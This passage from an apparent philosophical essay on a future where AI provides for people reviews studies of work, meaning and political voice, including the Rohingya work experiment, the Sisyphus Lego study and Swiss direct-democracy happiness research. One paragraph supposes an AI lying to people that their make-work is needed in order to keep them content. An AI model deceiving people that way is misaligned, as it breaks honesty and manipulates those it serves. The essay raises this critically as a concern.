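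After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked how little pay they would accept. About two-thirds were willing to work for nothing. More than half preferred the unpaid week to receiving about $2.50 for answering a short survey, although the average refugee had roughly that much in savings. Nearly everyone who wanted the extra week went on to do the work, so these were real choices.

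The job was modest. Four times a day, each worker walked round the block and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing by ticking pictures of people eating, napping or sitting at a tea stall. The researchers told the workers that charities needed this information to plan better services, but nobody would have gone hungry without the work. Hussam and colleagues remark that the refugees could have organised something similar themselves but had not done so.

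If such a small job can do so much good, an AI might keep people content by giving them similar work, which would be a case of Bostrom's artificial purpose. But the refugees believed that charities would use their tally sheets, whereas Ruth's neighbours would know that a machine could count tea drinkers without their help. If the AI lied to them about this, they would be living in the delusion that Suits described.

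The researchers also looked for the reason the work helped. A calendar of working days made no difference, and neither did a certificate that might have helped workers find another job. Working didn't noticeably change how people spent the rest of their time or what they bought. But wellbeing fell with each day since someone had last worked, so being an employee in name wasn't enough.

The clearest difference was in how people ranked themselves within their own families, where workers placed themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who received only cash. Once the researchers accounted for family rank, work made little difference to how people saw their standing in the wider community. The family effect came almost entirely from men, who felt more valuable at home when they worked and less valuable when they received only cash. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial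 Value of Employment*, men who received only cash also became slightly more depressed, while women became somewhat less depressed with either work or cash.

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that redundancy can hurt people even when someone provides for them. It also suggests that many people want their work to make them matter at home, which is a reserved domain. However, the refugees' families needed the money. Under the arrangement, no family would need anyone's wages, so a man who had felt valuable as a provider would have to become valuable in some other way. The benefits for women suggest that some people would find this easier than others, but that difference may reflect the participants' particular ideas about who should earn.

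The camp authorities governed all three groups equally, so the comparison cannot measure how much subordination harmed them. It does show that people can do better without gaining any power over those who rule them. The participants' willingness to work unpaid does not show that they accepted the restrictions, because they might have asked for more if they had been free to take other jobs.

### People who work beside AI

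Most people who have lost work to AI so far have either lost income too or found other work. Recent research is therefore mainly about people who still do their jobs alongside machines, and we learn less from it than from the refugee experiment about having nothing useful left to do.

Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four online experiments with more than 3,500 people, published in 2025 as *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did an office task, such as writing an email, with or without a chatbot, and then did a different task alone. The chatbot improved their work on the first task. On the second, people who had used it felt more in control but also more bored and less interested in the task. If this happens outside experiments, people who get used to help with everything else might neglect what only they can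 do. But the experiments were short and used tasks that few people would miss.

Osea Giuntella and colleagues used German surveys from 2000 to 2020 in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025). They found no general decline in life satisfaction or mental health among workers in occupations that AI could affect. They did find small declines in satisfaction when they relied instead on workers' own reports of using AI. Their data end before modern chatbots appeared, when AI still did very little of most people's work.

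In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely discussed 2024 paper, whose author had been a student there. The paper claimed that 82 per cent of scientists at a large company were less satisfied with their work after an AI tool took over much of the creative part. The mathematicians who grieved over OpenAI's papers are better evidence of this kind of loss, though they may not be typical, because newspapers don't choose whom to quote at random.

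### Toys that don't stay built

The Rohingya workers never had to watch anyone tear up the sheets they handed in. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested what happens when people see their work undone. They paid forty male students at Harvard to build small Lego figures, each from the same forty pieces. A student earned $2.00 for the first figure and eleven cents less for each one after that, until he decided to stop.

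Half of the students had their finished figures lined up in a growing row on the desk. For the others, in what the researchers named the Sisyphus condition, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average, and the Sisyphus group built 7.2. The typical student in the first group went on until the pay fell to about a dollar, while the typical student in the Sisyphus group stopped at $1.40. When the researchers paid other people to predict the difference, most guessed its direction correctly but thought it would be about half as large.

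Students who built quickly earned more per minute, so they had a good reason to continue for longer. When the figures stayed on the desk, the fast builders made many more than the slow ones. In the Sisyphus group, speed was hardly related to how many figures a student made. The students there seem to have become indifferent to the task, rather than calculating more coldly whether it was worth their time.

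In a companion experiment, students at MIT searched pages of random letters for pairs of the letter s, again for falling pay. They did the same task but saw different things happen to their finished sheets:

| What the experimenter did with each sheet | Students | Average sheets finished | Lowest pay accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at it and filed it under the student's name | 35 | 9.03 | 14.85 cents |
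| Put it on a pile without looking | 35 | 6.77 | 26.14 cents |
| Shredded it without looking | 34 | 6.34 | 28.29 cents |

Shredding the work was only slightly worse than ignoring it, and the difference could be chance. Having another person look at the page helped most. This is encouraging for the arrangement, because people could still notice each other's work no matter how little of it affected history. Ruth's actors perform for an audience, and few people would call a play a waste of effort just because it ends.

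Both experiments concern one form of insulation, in which someone else cancels the result of what a person does. The Sisyphus students are like Tomasz, whose treasury refills however he spends it. They are less like Ruth, because an AI that mends her broken leg removes a bad consequence of her climb but does not change the climb itself. So the experiments give us reason to worry about an AI that quietly reverses people's decisions, but much less reason to worry about one that only protects them from disaster.

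Ariely and colleagues also mention that ordering someone to do plainly pointless work can be a way to show who is in charge, as when prison guards in films make prisoners dig holes and fill them in. Some students may have disliked being treated like that more than they disliked losing the figures. If so, the experiment was partly about subordination. Unlike prisoners, though, the students could leave whenever they liked and keep their money.

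### Happiness and the vote in Switzerland

None of these experiments gave anyone a share in government. Switzerland offers a natural comparison because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws, overturn them or vote on public spending. Benjamin Constant thought that taking part in politics developed people's faculties. If it also makes them happier, we would expect people to be happier in the cantons where citizens can do these things more easily.

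In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored direct democracy in each Swiss canton from 1 to 6. They compared the scores with how satisfied more than 6,000 residents, interviewed in the early 1990s, were with their lives. After allowing for age, income, employment and other factors, they found that each extra point went with a rise of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who gave the highest possible answer. By that estimate, other things being equal, the share would be about eleven percentage points higher in Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest rights, than in Geneva, which had the weakest.

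Frey and Stutzer tested whether people were happier in the more democratic cantons only because of advantages such as better schools or lower taxes. They compared citizens with foreigners, who live under the same laws but mostly can't vote on them. Foreigners were also more satisfied in cantons with stronger direct democracy, but the difference was smaller than among citizens. Frey and Stutzer concluded that part of the benefit to citizens comes from having a say, apart from what the government then does for them.

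Unlike the earlier ones, this comparison bears directly on subordination and on having a share in making the laws. A Portuguese waiter in Basel might have love, family, worship and football but no say in the cantonal laws, which puts him close to Ruth's position. But he could move home and vote there, or eventually apply for Swiss citizenship. He might also be less happy for reasons unrelated to voting, such as living far from his parents.

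Later researchers doubted the result itself. Strong direct democracy is more common in German-speaking Switzerland than in the French-speaking and Italian-speaking parts, and people in different language regions may describe the same life differently. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), by David Dorn, Justina Fischer and colleagues, used newer surveys and found no reliable link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for such cultural differences. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter reached a similar conclusion in 2012, but found that people in cantons with more popular votes were more satisfied with how their democracy worked.

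Given the second half of that finding, Marta might have been no happier than a woman without a vote and still have thought her country better or more justly governed because she had one. Even if the original result had held up, it would have concerned only having more or fewer votes. Every Swiss citizen in the surveys could vote in national elections, so none lived under a government they had no share in.

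### What people's reports leave out

An hour of building toys, eight weeks of counting neighbours and a few years of visits to care homes are short compared with a human life. Everyone in these studies could also remember living in other ways, which a child born under the arrangement could not, and they all lived in a world where people still decided most important matters. The older experiments had so few participants that some of their results are probably wrong.

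Larger and longer studies could fix much of this, but they would still mostly measure how people feel. This matters even for the refugee study, where life satisfaction rose significantly both among those who worked and among those who only received money. If the researchers had asked only about life satisfaction, they might have concluded that work added little. They found the difference because they also asked about depression and self-worth, and tested people's memory.

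Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) analyzed a survey that asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries said yes more often than people in rich ones, although they were less satisfied with their lives, and the researchers traced much of the difference to religion. A very high share of people said yes in Togo, which one family has ruled since 1967. That counts against the idea that people need a share in government to feel their lives are meaningful.

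But people can feel that their lives are meaningful when they aren't, unless Richard Taylor is right that meaning comes from a person's own will. Taylor imagines a Sisyphus who loves rolling stones, and this Sisyphus would sincerely answer yes to the survey. Someone who agrees with Wolf would say he was mistaken. More data can't settle this, because the two sides would agree about everything Sisyphus felt.

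Dignity is harder still to measure. We can learn something about people's self-respect by asking about their self-worth, but the standing that others owe them doesn't depend on how they feel. In another Swiss study, from 2010, Rafael Lalive and Alois Stutzer compared communities by how strongly they had supported an equal rights amendment in a 1981 referendum. Where support had been stronger, the pay gap between men and women was smaller, but employed women were less satisfied with their lives than employed women in more traditional communities. Few people would conclude from this that women in the traditional communities were treated with more respect. Perhaps women in the other communities expected fairness and noticed when they didn't get it.

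Reports of wellbeing are still useful evidence. If most people under the arrangement were miserable, that would be a strong reason to change it, regardless of philosophical arguments about meaning. Contentment is weaker evidence in the arrangement's favor, especially on whether it subordinates people, because they may have learned not to want what they can't have.

A better experiment on subordination would be fairly easy to run. Some care homes could have a residents' council whose votes bind the manager, and others a council that can only give advice, which the manager nearly always takes. Residents might be equally happy in both, but those with the advisory council would still be right to say that the manager could ignore them.
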